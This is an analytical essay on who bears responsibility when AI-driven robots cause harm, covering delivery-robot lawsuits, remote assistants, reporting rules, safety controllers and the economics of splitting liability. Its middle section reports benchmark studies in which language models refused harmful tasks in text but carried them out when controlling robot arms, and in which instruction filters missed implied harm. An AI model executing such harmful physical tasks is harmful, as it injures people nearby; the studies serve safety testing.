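Holbrook had at least received training on the line. Trudy Perez, 73, was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University in September 2023 when a delivery robot crossed in front of her. Her lawsuit, described in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), alleges that the robot reversed without warning as she walked behind it and knocked her to the ground. She is suing Starship Technologies, which makes and runs the robots, for negligence and for supplying a defective product. The complaint also names an unidentified remote operator.

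Perez hadn't ordered food and had no contract with Starship. According to a police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize*, a Starship employee asked for her details so he could offer insurance information and "promo codes".

Arizona law requires a company that runs delivery robots to have an agent who actively monitors the robot and can take physical control of it. The complaint alleges that the agent either failed to step in or steered the robot into her. If the agent could see her and had time to act, the risk had an owner. If the robot had no view behind it, or the agent was watching too many robots at once, the law assigned the duty to someone who lacked the knowledge or the power to carry it out. A court would need the robot's video and records of the agent's workload to determine which was the case.

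Cortright (2026) reports in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* that a New Jersey cyclist says he plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over a collision with a robot. If one company takes the orders and another drives the robot, each may think the other is responsible for the choice of a busy route. In Estonia, a delivery robot entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people, according to *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026).

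Contracts are the weakest remedy for bystanders. A university could require the robot company to keep its robots away from a garage entrance where people walk behind them, but an attendant who notices the danger can't enforce that term and may not know whom to tell. Making every company liable to the injured person helps most with payment, because Perez wouldn't need to know in advance whether the fault lay with the software or the operator. But Arizona has largely abolished joint and several liability, so if a jury assigned part of the fault to the university, Perez might be unable to collect that part from Starship.

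To prevent the injury, the law would have to assign the duty to a named company and make sure the company could carry it out. Arizona's rule assigns the duty. Limiting how many robots one agent may watch, or requiring rear sensors, would do more to make sure the company could fulfill it.

### The remote assistant

A remote operator can also make it harder to say who was in control. Self-driving companies rely on remote workers to help their cars with difficult situations. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes the practice as largely unknown to the public before the senator's investigation began in February 2026. Companies usually call these workers assistants and say they don't drive.

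Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, objects to this. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, a 2026 essay, imagines a shuttle that follows a fixed track on a public road, so that the only decision is whether to stop or go at traffic lights. A driver on board who accelerates through a red light is plainly responsible for the crash. Koopman then changes one thing at a time:

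- The driver moves to a remote office and watches by video.
- Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
- Software takes over most of the decisions and asks the person only when it is unsure of the colour of a light.
- The person's answer goes into a machine-learning model instead of conventional software, but the shuttle still moves whenever the answer is "go".
- The company changes the person's job title from operator to assistant.

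After the last change in the sequence, the company says that no person was driving, so the crash must come from a design defect, even though the machine itself has not changed. Koopman can find no point at which the person stops being a driver, except that the company says so. He calls this laundering, because a human mistake passes through the AI system and is then treated as a fault that no person made.

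The distinction affects what an injured person has to prove. In an ordinary negligence case, they must show that somebody was careless, and the employer usually has to pay for an employee's carelessness at work. In a product case, they may have to show what was wrong with the design, which often requires expensive experts. Companies can also be negligent in their own right, and Perez has sued Starship on that basis, so Koopman goes too far in saying that companies are immune from negligence claims when their technology causes harm. But the Holbrook ruling gives him some support, because the judge refused to let a negligence claim over a control program proceed alongside the product claim.

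His scenario resembles real events. In January 2024 a Waymo robotaxi ran a red light after a wrong command from a remote operator, and a moped rider fell, apparently while reacting to the car. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a more recent case. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause.

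The car had stopped correctly, so the software would have been safer without the agent's help. The agent could have kept the car stopped and, depending on what the video showed, may have known enough to do so. The industry disputes whether the agent also had a duty to the children. The company's duty is easier to establish, because Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. The company is therefore responsible for following the school bus rule, whatever the agent's job title.

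If agents are personally answerable, a worker who has a few seconds, a limited view and several cars to help could become another crumple zone, taking the blame for harm they had little power to prevent. In a set of slides, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) proposes holding both the agent and the employer accountable, but only to the degree that each avoidably contributed to the harm. An agent who received a blurred picture would then bear little responsibility, and the employer that supplied it would bear more.

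The single-company position closes this gap most directly, because if one company answers for everything the vehicle or robot does, including what its remote staff tell it to do, the label given to those staff no longer matters. Dividing duties by contract is more likely to widen the gap, because a company can hire remote staff through a contractor abroad and state in the contract that they have no safety role. Joint and several liability would then help an injured person only if a court first accepted that the contractor owed that person a duty. Separate duties on model providers could require them to test how their models respond to bad advice from remote staff. The warehouse robot would need the same test if remote staff told it which carton to pull.

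### When the robot changes or its supplier leaves

A supplier that can update its robots can deal with a risk that nobody noticed at the start. After Serve Robotics' delivery robots crashed into bus shelters, the company updated their software to slow them down near the shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. Restaurants and pedestrians could not have made that change.

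An update can also leave part of the problem in place. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. By then, officials in Texas had counted at least 19 times that its cars illegally passed school buses that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). A month after the recall, the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer. The update couldn't correct a mistake by the person advising the software, so somebody had to check the car, the update and the remote staff together. Waymo could do this because it ran all of them. In the warehouse, the provider, the integrator and a remote contractor might each check only their own part.

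Models also go out of date faster than robots wear out. NVIDIA announced a version of its GR00T robot model for commercial use in April 2026 and introduced its successor on 9 November. An integrator that downloaded the April version can keep it, but can't make NVIDIA keep looking for faults in it. A provider may withdraw an online model before the integrator has finished testing its replacement. A five-year lease could span several such changes. The integrator has to keep the robot safe throughout, even though the provider decides whether to correct an old model or keep it running.

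Sometimes the whole service ends. In December 2024 Embodied, a Californian company, announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. Its $799 robot Moxie, which talked with young children, depended on language models that ran in the cloud, so the closure meant it would soon stop working. The company later released software that let technically able owners run the robot from their own computers. Losing a robot that only talks is mostly a disappointment, but it is dangerous if a robot stops while holding a patient. If a robot keeps running on downloaded weights after its supplier has gone, it may never receive another correction.

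A healthy company can also leave. Starship, which had expanded to 67 US campuses, announced in May 2026 that it would concentrate on grocery deliveries, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). Avride, a competitor, is taking over 21 of those campuses with its own robots. At Bowling Green State University in Ohio, the new robots are much larger than the ones Starship had run there for five years. Starship's staff probably know which crossings and doorways caused trouble, but Avride may have to rediscover them unless the university's contract required Starship to share what it learned.

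Contracts are well suited to these problems if the customer thinks of them before signing. A university can ask for the incident records at the end of the service, and an integrator can ask for a year's notice before a provider withdraws a model. Separate duties on providers would give the same protection to small customers that can't negotiate for it. The single-company position is weak here because the company that signed for the robot may be the one that fails, and neither a contract nor a legal duty can make a bankrupt company write an update. The other liable companies, an insurer or a fund can still pay for injuries, but preventing injuries may require someone with the authority to take the robots out of use. In a workplace, that would be the employer, if it knew that support had ended. If a customer retrains the model, the change may also create a new danger without counting as a substantial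 modification, which would leave nobody to sign for it.

### Who holds the records and who must report

A party can't own a risk it never hears about. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Waymo and school buses, prompted by a news story about a single car in Atlanta. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists no reports from the manufacturer. NHTSA's standing order on automated driving requires companies to report certain crashes, so it doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

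Austin's school district then supplied many of the reports. Its buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arms, so its evidence didn't depend on Waymo. Pedestrians on a pavement have no such record, and warehouse workers have one only if their employer has a camera in the aisle.

Reporting rules mostly cover injuries and require reports to public authorities or insurers. They apply unevenly to injuries such as a broken ankle.

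| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Does it cover the broken ankle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety rules | The employer | Deaths within 8 hours, and hospital admissions, amputations or loss of an eye within 24 | Only if a hospital admits the worker |
| German accident insurance law | The employer | Injuries that keep someone off work for more than three days | Yes |
| NHTSA's standing order | Companies that make or run automated vehicles | Certain crashes on public roads | No |
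| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | The legal manufacturer | A machine that breaks the rules and puts people at risk | Only if the integrator hears of the accident and concludes that the robot broke the rules |

None of these rules requires anyone to tell the model provider about an injury. An employer could report the injury on time, and the regulator could record its cause as a falling carton, without either noting which version of the model had planned the movement.

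The Machinery Regulation will also require some machines to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, but the requirement covers software that performs a safety function. The warehouse robot would therefore have to keep the records of its safety-rated controller, which worked, but not necessarily those of the planning model, which chose the wrong carton. The model provider may already have deleted its own copy of the planning records.

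Separate duties on providers would do most to close this gap, if they required providers to keep the plans for a fixed period and accept reports from anyone. The integrator would still have to pass the reports on, which a contract can require. Liability works too late. A court can order a company to disclose its records once an injured person has sued, but if a stack wobbles without falling, nobody is injured and there is no lawsuit in which to order disclosure.

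## Whether safety can be checked one layer at a time

Suppose the warehouse does report the wobbling stack, and the report reaches the model provider. The provider runs its tests again, and the model passes. The integrator tests the gripper and the cameras, and they pass too. Either the companies have missed a fault in one of the parts, or the danger exists only when the parts work together.

Dividing duties by layer works well only if each company can show its own part is safe without relying on the others. Engineers have done this for decades with the functions that stop a machine, but it is much less clear that anyone can do it for a general AI model.

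### How a safety-rated controller works

The best evidence that companies can check layers separately is the safety-rated controller. It has its own inputs, such as a laser scanner that measures the distance to anything nearby, joint sensors that measure speed, and the emergency stop button. Many times a second, it compares these readings with limits the integrator has set, without taking the model's command into account. If a reading breaks a limit, the controller slows or stops the motors.

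The rating depends on what happens when part of the controller fails, since any computer can compare numbers with limits. A typical controller has two channels that do the same calculation independently. If they disagree, or if one stops responding, the robot stops. A common rating for robots, performance level d, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation. A failure counts as dangerous if it leaves people unprotected, so this limit doesn't include faults that only stop the robot.

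The integrator can work out the distance limit in advance. The robot in the earlier example took 0.7 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second and travelled 0.45 metres while stopping. Standards commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so someone approaching the robot covers 1.12 metres in those 0.7 seconds. The controller must therefore begin the stop while the person is at least 1.57 metres away, plus an allowance for scanner measurement errors. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, the distance grows to 3.32 metres.

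This calculation doesn't depend on the model, so the manufacturer can certify the controller before anyone has chosen a model, and the provider can replace the model without affecting the certificate. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) states the principle bluntly in its title.

Some test results support checking safety one layer at a time. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid robot, most of the four models tested failed to work out the right reduced speed when a rule required the robot to slow down. The researchers recommend fixed rules for any limit with an unambiguous trigger.

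Simple sensors also make it easier to prove that a stop is reliable. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) tested both the camera and the bumper of a robot meant for a public library, but only the bumper was part of a safety function. In a park-cleaning trial, visual detection missed the leg of a charcoal grill. Such a mistake matters less if a bumper will stop the robot on contact.

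### Digit 5 and robots that can fall over

Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a humanoid unveiled in September 2026, shows what manufacturers hope to gain from such controls. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility designed the new model to work near people without barriers, and to stop or sit down to avoid a collision. The company's chief business officer argued that a warehouse can't build a plexiglass enclosure around each of 150 robots.

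If the stopping function is sound, a warehouse could rely on it and concentrate on what the robot does with the goods. Whether it can depends on how Agility built the function. The company says that AI algorithms and new sensors detect people, and that a software-based safety control mechanism runs the robot's response. It is unclear from this description whether a certified sensor can trigger the stop without the AI. If one can, the argument for separate checks holds. If the stop depends on the AI recognising a person, somebody has to prove that the AI is as reliable as the rest of the controller.

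Google DeepMind's models can detect people entering a robot's working area and stop the robot, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The newer design in Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) could have the same uncertainty. A monitor outside the planning model can stop the robot under preset rules without waiting for the model to finish reasoning, but the monitor may itself use a small AI model, which would make it harder to certify.

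Legs also make a robot harder to stop safely. An industrial arm can usually cut power to its motors and let its brakes hold it in place, but a humanoid that loses power may fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that moves small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain, which is a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, guards the open side of the work area. When someone crosses the beams, the safety controller sends the robot a stop message but leaves the robot's power on. The robot then has to act on the message and keep its balance, so the stop also depends on software from the robot's manufacturer. The integrator therefore can't use the controller's certificate alone to show that the stop works.

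### Harm at a safe speed

A perfect controller would still have let the stack fall in aisle four, because the hazard was semantic. Similarly, a care robot can hand a resident the wrong medicine slowly and gently. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research laboratory for robot safety, give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler and point out that existing standards deal with immediate harm on impact. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* leaves rules such as not handing over a tool blade-first to future study, because applying them requires understanding the situation.

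Preventing this kind of harm can require information from several companies. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) imagine a care home resident who asks a robot for insulin. The robot should decline, call a nurse and record the exchange. The model provider can train its model to be careful with medicine, but it doesn't know whether this robot has permission to deliver insulin in this building, or whether a nurse has already given today's dose. Eide and Holt conclude that the model, the finished system and its use at a particular site each need a check. They promote their own schemes for the second and third checks, but the insulin example is persuasive without them.

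In their survey of safety research, *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reject a purely component-by-component analysis for a similar reason. A perception model that is harmless by itself can become hazardous once a company connects it to motors.

A defender of division by layer could reply that the model's judgement is one more part to test. If the provider could show that its model reliably avoids dangerous plans, the integrator could use that result the way it uses the manufacturer's stopping distance. This claim is empirical, and several groups tested parts of it in 2026.

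### What tests of robot models have found

Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark with its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July 2026. It measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls involving the model that moves the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A planner with these abilities might have paused before pulling out the carton in aisle four. But Google DeepMind put the benchmark scores in a separate technical report, and the figures in its launch material come from narrower tests.

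*Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells AI support agents, takes its figures from Google DeepMind's charts. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model, scored 97.9% for following safety instructions, up from 47.2% for the version released in April. It scored 93.0% for detecting people within a metre, up from 51.1%. Providers can evidently improve these scores quickly. However, a model that gets 7% of such cases wrong can't replace a controller that has less than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

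*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes tests of the same planner in three setups. By Utomo's figures, it scored 74.0% when directing a person operating a robot remotely, 60.0% with a vision-language-action model on a real robot, and 42.9% with another such model in simulation. These tests measured performance, not safety, but they bear on separate checks because they show how much a planner's results can depend on what carries out its plans.

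In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in safety behaviour. They gave seven leading AI models five harmful tasks for a two-armed robot. One task was to attack a doll, and the other four sounded ordinary but were dangerous because of the objects involved. The researchers kept each model the same and changed only how it received the task and controlled the robot.

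| How the model worked | Share of harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Answered a user in text | 73% |
| Wrote a plan in text, after being told that it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote a program to move a simulated robot | 25% |
| Moved the simulated gripper using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Set the simulated robot's joint angles | 19% |

The list of objects made no real difference, so poor object recognition can't be the whole explanation. On a physical robot, six models refused 18% of the 612 trials in which they controlled the gripper, and three refused 41% of the 252 trials in which they set the joint angles. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot. Models sometimes failed to recognise an object, and sometimes named it correctly but didn't predict what would happen to it.

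These percentages come from only five tasks with one wording each, so they are not estimates of how often a warehouse robot would do harm. But they show a problem with checking each layer separately, because the integrator usually decides how to connect a model to a robot. A provider could accurately report the 84% result, and an integrator could then build a robot that behaves more like the 19% one without changing the model. However, the simulated and physical results for gripper control were close, so a provider could learn a good deal by testing its model through a realistic robot interface, without visiting any customer's site.

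Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, independently tested two vision-language-action models, which output only movements and can't refuse in words. In five simulated kitchen tasks, they added a harmless or harmful reason to each instruction without changing the required movement. One model, π0.5, completed 97.1% of 175 runs with a harmless reason, and between 95.4% and 96.6% of 175 runs at each of three levels of harm, from implied to openly stated.

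The second model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of its 560 runs in which the instruction included an added reason, including the harmless ones, because it couldn't follow the longer instructions. A tester who tried only the harmful requests would have mistaken this failure for caution.

Karne and Balaji also tested filters that read an instruction before the robot moves. These caught most requests that stated the harm bluntly but few that implied it, although people recognised the intent in 82% of the implied cases. A simple statistical test on the models' internal activity could tell harmful instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly before robot training, but less well afterwards, especially when the harm was implied. A safeguard that a provider tested on its original model may therefore weaken when an integrator trains that model further. But the experiment covered only one simulated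 kitchen and could not separate the effects of general robot training from those of fine-tuning for these tasks.

*LEASH* (2026) reports more encouraging results on a benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. Without extra protection, models did things like dropping a phone into water and carrying a cup of milk over a power strip. A safeguard called LEASH reduced harm with all six models tested, which came from four companies. With the safeguard, four of the models did no harm on the physical robot. An integrator may therefore be able to reduce semantic hazards without the provider's help, but thirteen physical tasks are too few to show how often the safeguard would fail in daily use.

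### An illustration of what remains

An invented example shows how these safeguards combine. A robot makes *N* = 10,000 movements and 100 mistakes a day, as in the calculation by Rachman and colleagues. Suppose ten of the mistakes are unsafe commands, a rate of *u* = 0.001 per movement. Eight are physical hazards, such as moving too fast near a person, and two are semantic, so the physical share is *p* = 0.8.

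The controller catches 99% of the physical hazards (*c* = 0.99) and none of the semantic ones. The number of unsafe commands that get through each day is:

*N* × *u* × (1 − *c* × *p*) = 10,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.8) = 2.08

The controller stops 79% of the unsafe commands, and 96% of those that remain are semantic, so a better controller would hardly help. If it missed only one physical hazard in 1,000, the number of unsafe commands getting through would fall from about 2.08 to 2.01 a day. Most of these commands would hurt nobody. But if a person is in the wrong place one time in 1,000, the robot will injure someone about every 480 days with the current controller.

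The integrator then adds a second AI model to check each plan. In tests, this checker catches 90% of semantic hazards. If its errors are unrelated to the planner's, it will miss 10% of the two semantic hazards a day, or 0.2 a day. But the checker is needed only when the planner has made a mistake, and a case that misleads one model may mislead the other. Suppose both models were built from the same general model, and the checker misses 60% of the planner's dangerous plans. The robot then carries out 1.2 dangerous plans a day, six times as many as if the errors were unrelated.

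The probability that both the planner and the checker fail is P(planner fails) × P(checker fails, given that the planner has failed). The checker's ordinary test result gives only its overall failure rate, which can be used as the second factor only if the two components' errors are independent.

Errors in physical protection can be correlated too. Suppose the controller relies on the same camera as the planner, and glare affects both during 5% of physical hazards. If the controller catches only half of those hazards and 99% of the others, about 0.28 physical hazards a day get through instead of 0.08.

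| Safeguards | Physical hazards left per day | Semantic hazards left per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Controller with its own sensors | 0.08 | 2 | 2.08 |
| Controller that shares the planner's camera | 0.28 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Controller with its own sensors, plus a checker with independent errors | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Controller with its own sensors, plus a checker with correlated errors | 0.08 | 1.2 | 1.28 |

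Neither the planner's provider nor the checker's could discover the 60% figure by testing only its own product, because measuring it requires running the checker on the planner's mistakes. Adding more checkers may not help much. In Karne and Balaji's experiment, the three main filters flagged 6%, 0% and 0% of the requests that implied harm, so all three together would have caught only about 6%.

### Two tools from car safety

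Carmakers have a similar problem, because they buy chips and software from companies that may never see the finished car. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems, gives firms two ways to pass assumptions to each other.

A safety element out of context is a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the future vehicle, designs and tests the part on that basis, and gives customers the assumptions along with the test evidence. Each carmaker must check that the assumptions hold for its own vehicle. If one doesn't, the carmaker has to change the vehicle, get the part changed, or show that the difference is harmless.

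For example, a supplier might sell a brake chip that detects its own faults within 10 milliseconds, assuming the brakes can safely go that long without a valid command. A carmaker can rely on the supplier's tests if its brakes can tolerate 50 milliseconds, but must find another solution if they can tolerate only 5. In either case, the carmaker doesn't need to know how the supplier designed the chip.

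The other tool, the development interface agreement, is for companies working on a known vehicle. The customer and supplier agree on which safety activities each will carry out, who is responsible for them at each company, and what documents and test results they will exchange. Such an agreement could have settled in advance whether Volvo's emergency braking or Uber's driving system had priority in the Tempe test car. It resembles the better contract for aisle four, except that ISO 26262 requires one when companies divide safety-related development. The law doesn't generally require companies to follow the standard, but many carmakers require their suppliers to.

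A provider of downloadable weights could use the first tool by publishing the same assumptions for everyone. The second tool requires negotiation, so a small integrator might find it as hard to get as any other special term.

Neither tool fits a planning model exactly. ISO 26262 deals with harm caused by malfunctions, but the planner in aisle four may have worked as designed. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. A robot model would need ISO 26262's method for passing on assumptions, applied to the failures ISO 21448 covers.

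### What a model provider would have to state

An assumption is useful only if the integrator can check it. Google's ban on safety-critical uses gives an integrator no condition that it could meet in order to use the model safely. For the planner in aisle four, a more useful set of statements might look like this, with invented figures:

| Subject | What the provider states | What the integrator checks |
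|---|---|---|
| Version | The results apply to this release, without further training | The robot runs this release, or the fine-tuned version passes the same tests |
| Interface | The model had two camera views and a choice of 12 actions | The robot gives it the same views and choices |
| Conditions | Cartons of up to 30 kilograms, in stacks of up to 1.5 metres, under normal lighting | The warehouse's goods, stacks and lamps |
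| Failure rate | The model chose a supporting carton in 40 of 1,000 tests | The site has another safeguard for that 4% |
| Other protection | A separate safety-rated controller keeps the arm away from people | The controller's certificate and settings |
| Origin | The general model from which the provider developed the planner | Any checker has a different origin, and someone has tested it on this planner's mistakes |

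With these statements, the integrator wouldn't need the provider's training data or engineers. It would depend on the provider only for six specific things that it could mostly verify. Providers might object to the last row, since they often treat a model's origins as a trade secret.

The conditions are the hardest part to write. A brake chip receives only a few kinds of signal, so its supplier can list nearly everything that matters. A general model accepts any request a supervisor types, and its behaviour may depend on something nobody thought to vary in the tests, such as a person kneeling behind the stack. Restricting supervisors to tested requests would make the statements more reliable but remove some of the flexibility the customer wanted.

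For everything else, the companies need evidence from the finished robot at work. Eide and Holt propose authorising one robot for one type of task at one site. For a robot that works near people in an institution such as a care home, their example requires at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one intervention in the minimum trial. Such a trial tests all the layers together. But one intervention in 400 hours is statistically compatible with a true rate almost five times the limit, and Eide and Holt acknowledge that they haven't validated their thresholds. If the provider replaces the model after the trial, someone must decide how many of the trial hours still count, and neither the provider nor the care home can work that out from its own records.

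## How the division changes what each company spends on safety

A company that bears only part of a loss may decide not to pay for a precaution that it knows would prevent an accident. Suppose the provider of the warehouse's planning model could spend $40,000 to test the model on many more pictures of stacks and retrain it. This would cut the chance of a $900,000 loss from a severe injury by ten percentage points. The expected saving is 10% of $900,000, or $90,000, well above the cost. But a provider that bears a third of any loss saves only $30,000. The precaution would leave it $10,000 worse off, so the provider will skip it unless it has another reason to act, such as its reputation.

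How the companies split the bill affects how likely the worker is to get hurt, even though it might not change the $900,000 she would collect after an injury.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, recalls that the only economic question about accidents used to be how best to compensate the victims. In the early 1960s, the law professor Guido Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that rules about who pays also change how people behave before an accident. Calabresi later treated it as "axiomatic" that accident law should mainly reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. In practice, this means making the "cheapest cost avoider" responsible, which is the party that can prevent the accident for the least money.

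Suppose the integrator and the warehouse could each achieve the same ten-point reduction, and that one precaution is enough. The integrator could fit gates to the aisles for $70,000, or the warehouse could spread its goods over more floor space for $120,000. If the provider bears the whole loss, it spends $40,000 to save $90,000. If the integrator bears it, the worker is just as safe, but the precaution costs $30,000 more than necessary. If the warehouse bears it, nobody takes a precaution, because the extra floor space would cost more than the $90,000 it would save.

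A 2019 Cato Institute article takes a view of car crashes that is close to the single-company position on robots. It argues that vehicle makers should pay for crashes because they are in the best position to reduce and insure the costs, while courts and drivers have to weigh costs and benefits they aren't equipped to judge.

The idea is harder to apply when several companies can each reduce a harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economics of accident law, warns that any company that bears none of the loss is then likely to underinvest in prevention. Which company can prevent harm most cheaply also depends on the hazard. The provider can best correct a model that misjudges stacks, but only the warehouse can cheaply keep its walkways clear.

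### Could the companies bargain their way out?

Coase's work suggests that how the law divides liability may matter less than it seems. Suppose the law puts the whole $900,000 on the integrator, which would otherwise spend $70,000 on gates. The integrator could offer the provider $55,000 to test and retrain the model instead. Both companies would then be $15,000 better off, and the worker would be as safe as before. If companies could bargain freely and at no cost, they would always move the job to whoever could do it most cheaply, and the law would determine only who ends up paying.

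Bargaining could also lead the provider to take the precaution when the three companies split the loss equally. The integrator and the warehouse would each save $30,000 if the provider took it, so each could pay the provider $10,000 to do so, and all three companies would gain.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar result for AI, using an economic model in which one model provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice. The provider and the firms can all pay for more safety training. At first, only the firms bear the cost of accidents. When a regulator moves part of that liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees, and safety spending and profits stay the same.

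That result depends on an assumption that may not hold for robot companies. In this version of the model, the provider and each firm bargain over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee, so they must be able to agree on that spending and rely on the agreement. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) describes a market in which a buyer can't tell whether a poor result came from chance or from a provider that deliberately lowered the quality. An integrator that paid $55,000 for extra testing would have the same difficulty, because neither one bad plan nor a month of good ones would prove whether the provider had done the work. Payment by results can help, but the same paper finds that existing designs for such contracts can fail when the customer is free to leave at any time.

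Bargaining also gets harder as the number of customers grows. If 30 integrators would each save $3,000 from a better model, they would save $90,000 together, but each would prefer to let the others pay for it. Regulation doesn't necessarily give integrators more bargaining power. Reed and colleagues note that regulated companies commonly negotiate with their suppliers for information and promises about performance, but they expect AI providers to resist such terms for systems that act on their own, because the main risk is so unpredictable.

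A more basic problem is that the worker is not part of the negotiation. Suppose the law made the companies pay only $300,000 of her $900,000 loss, for example by capping damages. The precaution would then save the companies a total of $30,000, less than its $40,000 cost, so no bargain among them could make it worth buying. Coase's argument applies to the whole loss only if everyone who bears part of it can bargain, or if the law makes the companies pay all of it.

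### Why fixed shares weaken incentives

Without a side payment, the provider in the example needs to bear at least 44% of the loss for a $40,000 precaution that saves $90,000 to pay for itself, since $40,000 is 44% of $90,000. If the integrator had a separate precaution with the same cost and benefit, an equal split would give both companies a reason to act. With three such companies, no split would work, because three shares of 44% add up to more than 100%. No split would work for two companies either if each precaution cost $80,000 and saved $90,000. Both precautions would still be worth taking, but each company would need to bear 89% of the loss.

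Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that the problem is general and doesn't come from choosing the wrong shares. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the assumptions in full:

- There are *n* > 1 members of a team. Member *i* chooses an effort *a*ᵢ ≥ 0, which costs it *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ).
- Their efforts produce a joint output worth *x*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). Output rises smoothly with each member's effort, and extra effort never becomes more productive as a member does more of it. The cost of effort also rises smoothly, and extra effort never becomes cheaper.
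- Each member cares only about its payment minus the cost of its effort.
- Payments can depend only on total output, because nobody can observe anyone else's effort. Member *i* receives *s*ᵢ(*x*), and the payments always add up to the output: Σ *s*ᵢ(*x*) = *x*.
- The efforts *a*\* that maximise the surplus, *x*(*a*) − Σ *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ), are all above zero, and the surplus is positive.

Under these assumptions, no sharing rule makes *a*\* an equilibrium, so under any rule at least one member can gain by changing its own effort alone.

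At the best level of effort, the last dollar a member spends adds one dollar to output. If the member keeps that dollar, output falls by a dollar, so the rule has to cut its payment by at least a dollar to deter it. But nobody can tell which member cut back, so the rule must cut every member's payment by at least a dollar, or at least *n* dollars in all. The payments have to add up to output, so together they can fall by only one dollar.

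For robots, the output is the harm the companies avoid, and the efforts are their precautions. The theorem assumes that output is certain, whereas accidents depend on chance. The arithmetic of fixed shares is still the same for companies that care about their average losses.

Holmstrom's solution is to drop the requirement that the companies' payments add up to what the worker receives. If each of the three companies had to pay the full $900,000 after an accident, the provider would save $90,000 by testing its model, so it would test it. The worker would receive $900,000, and the other $1.8 million could go to a public fund. The companies would then have a strong reason to hide accidents, or to settle privately with the worker to avoid paying the fund. A small integrator also couldn't pay $900,000.

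Better measurement is another possible solution. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper on Holmstrom's problem, finds that payments can generally add up to the total being shared and still produce the best efforts if enough separate outputs can be observed. The number of outputs must exceed the total number of choices the members make divided by one less than the number of members. Three companies that each choose one level of care would need at least two measures (3 ÷ 2 = 1.5). If each company made two separate choices, they would need at least four (6 ÷ 2 = 3). Accident records are one measure, and others could be near misses or the model's score on a shared set of test pictures. The condition counts measures in an abstract model, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular pair of robot records would be enough.

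### Making the company that failed pay for everything

The theorem does not apply to a negligence rule, because under that rule what each company pays depends on what it did. A court decides which precautions were reasonable. A company that took them pays nothing, and if only one company fell short, it pays the whole loss.

Suppose the provider's precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 15% to 5%. The law lets the worker recover from the integrator without proving fault, so that she is paid in either case. The integrator can then recover the full amount from the provider, but only if the provider skipped a test that the court considers reasonable. Skipping the test would give the provider an expected liability of $135,000 (15% of $900,000), so it prefers to spend $40,000 on the test. The integrator still bears the remaining 5% risk, an expected loss of $45,000, which gives it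 a reason to take any cheap precautions of its own.

The payments add up to the worker's loss, as Holmstrom required, but they no longer depend only on whether an accident occurred. This is why records and test results are so important to any division of liability. If the court can't find out what the provider did, the companies again have to split the loss by guesswork.

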